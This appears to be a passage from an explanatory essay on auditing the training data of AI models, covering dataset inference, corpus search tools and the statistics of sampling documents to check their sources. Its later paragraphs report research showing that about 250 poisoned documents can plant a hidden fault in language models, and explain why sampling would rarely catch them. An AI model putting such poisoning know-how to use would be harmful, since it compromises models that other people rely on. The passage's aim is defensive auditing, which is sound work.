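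Tests of a whole collection are more promising because they combine many weak signals. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini and colleagues (2024) distinguished training sets from unused ones across different parts of a public corpus, with no false positives. The method needs similar text that the developer could not have used, such as an author's unpublished drafts. A newspaper that has published everything it wrote may have no suitable text for comparison.

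An auditor can search an open corpus directly. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the trillions of tokens in a model's training data for exact passages from the model's answer and returns matches in seconds. A match shows that the passage was in the corpus, but not that it caused the answer, and the search misses paraphrases. A developer with a private corpus could offer an auditor a similar search tool. The X-ray company's auditor could then search for distinctive sentences from hospital C's reports without receiving a copy of the corpus.

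### What 300 documents can show

An auditor with access to the corpus can also pick documents and trace them back to their sources, as the device auditor did with the X-rays. For each one, the auditor looks up the hash in the manifest, finds the entry in the source register, and checks it against the crawl log or contract. If each document takes half an hour and the auditor charges $200 an hour, tracing 300 documents costs $30,000.

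The auditor must draw the sample from the files that went into training, because a sample drawn from the register would miss any undeclared source.

Suppose the corpus has 10 billion documents, and all 300 in the sample come from declared sources. If *p* is the undeclared share of the corpus, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The auditor can find the largest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence by setting that chance to 5%:

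(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The undeclared share is therefore probably below about 1%. That is a useful result for someone who wants to know whether the register describes the corpus fairly. But 1% of 10 billion is 100 million documents, enough to hold the complete archives of many newspapers. The chance of catching undeclared documents falls quickly as their number drops:

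| Undeclared documents in 10 billion | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | Almost 100% |
| 100 million | 95% |
| 10 million | 26% |
| 250 | About 1 in 130,000 |

The last row matters because of data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in the training data to make a model misbehave. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden fault in language models of very different sizes. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, yet poisoning it took no more documents. The researchers tested a simple fault that made the models produce nonsense, and they did not test models as large as today's frontier models. Still, the result means an auditor cannot dismiss a tiny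 share of bad data as harmless.

The auditor would need to sample about 120 million documents to have a 95% chance of drawing even one of 250 poisoned ones. Reading them at one minute each would take 1,000 people a year. The auditor might also fail to recognise a poisoned document. Such a document could also come from a declared source. If a stranger edits a page on a website that the developer has listed correctly, every entry in the register will still be true.

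Developers have to control who can add text to the corpus, as well as sample what is there. Notified bodies already ask device makers about data poisoning and supplier security. A frontier developer can record which sources outsiders can edit, hold back new or recently changed pages until it has checked them, and limit how much any unfamiliar source contributes. It can also compare each file's hash with the one the supplier recorded, to check whether anyone altered the file in transit.

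Sampling can work much better once the developer has divided the corpus by source. If all 250 poisoned documents came from a small supplier that provided 5,000, a sample of 300 from that supplier would contain about 15 of them. If they were scattered across 250 websites in the crawl, sampling by source would hardly help, and the developer would have to rely on its filters and on tests of the finished model.
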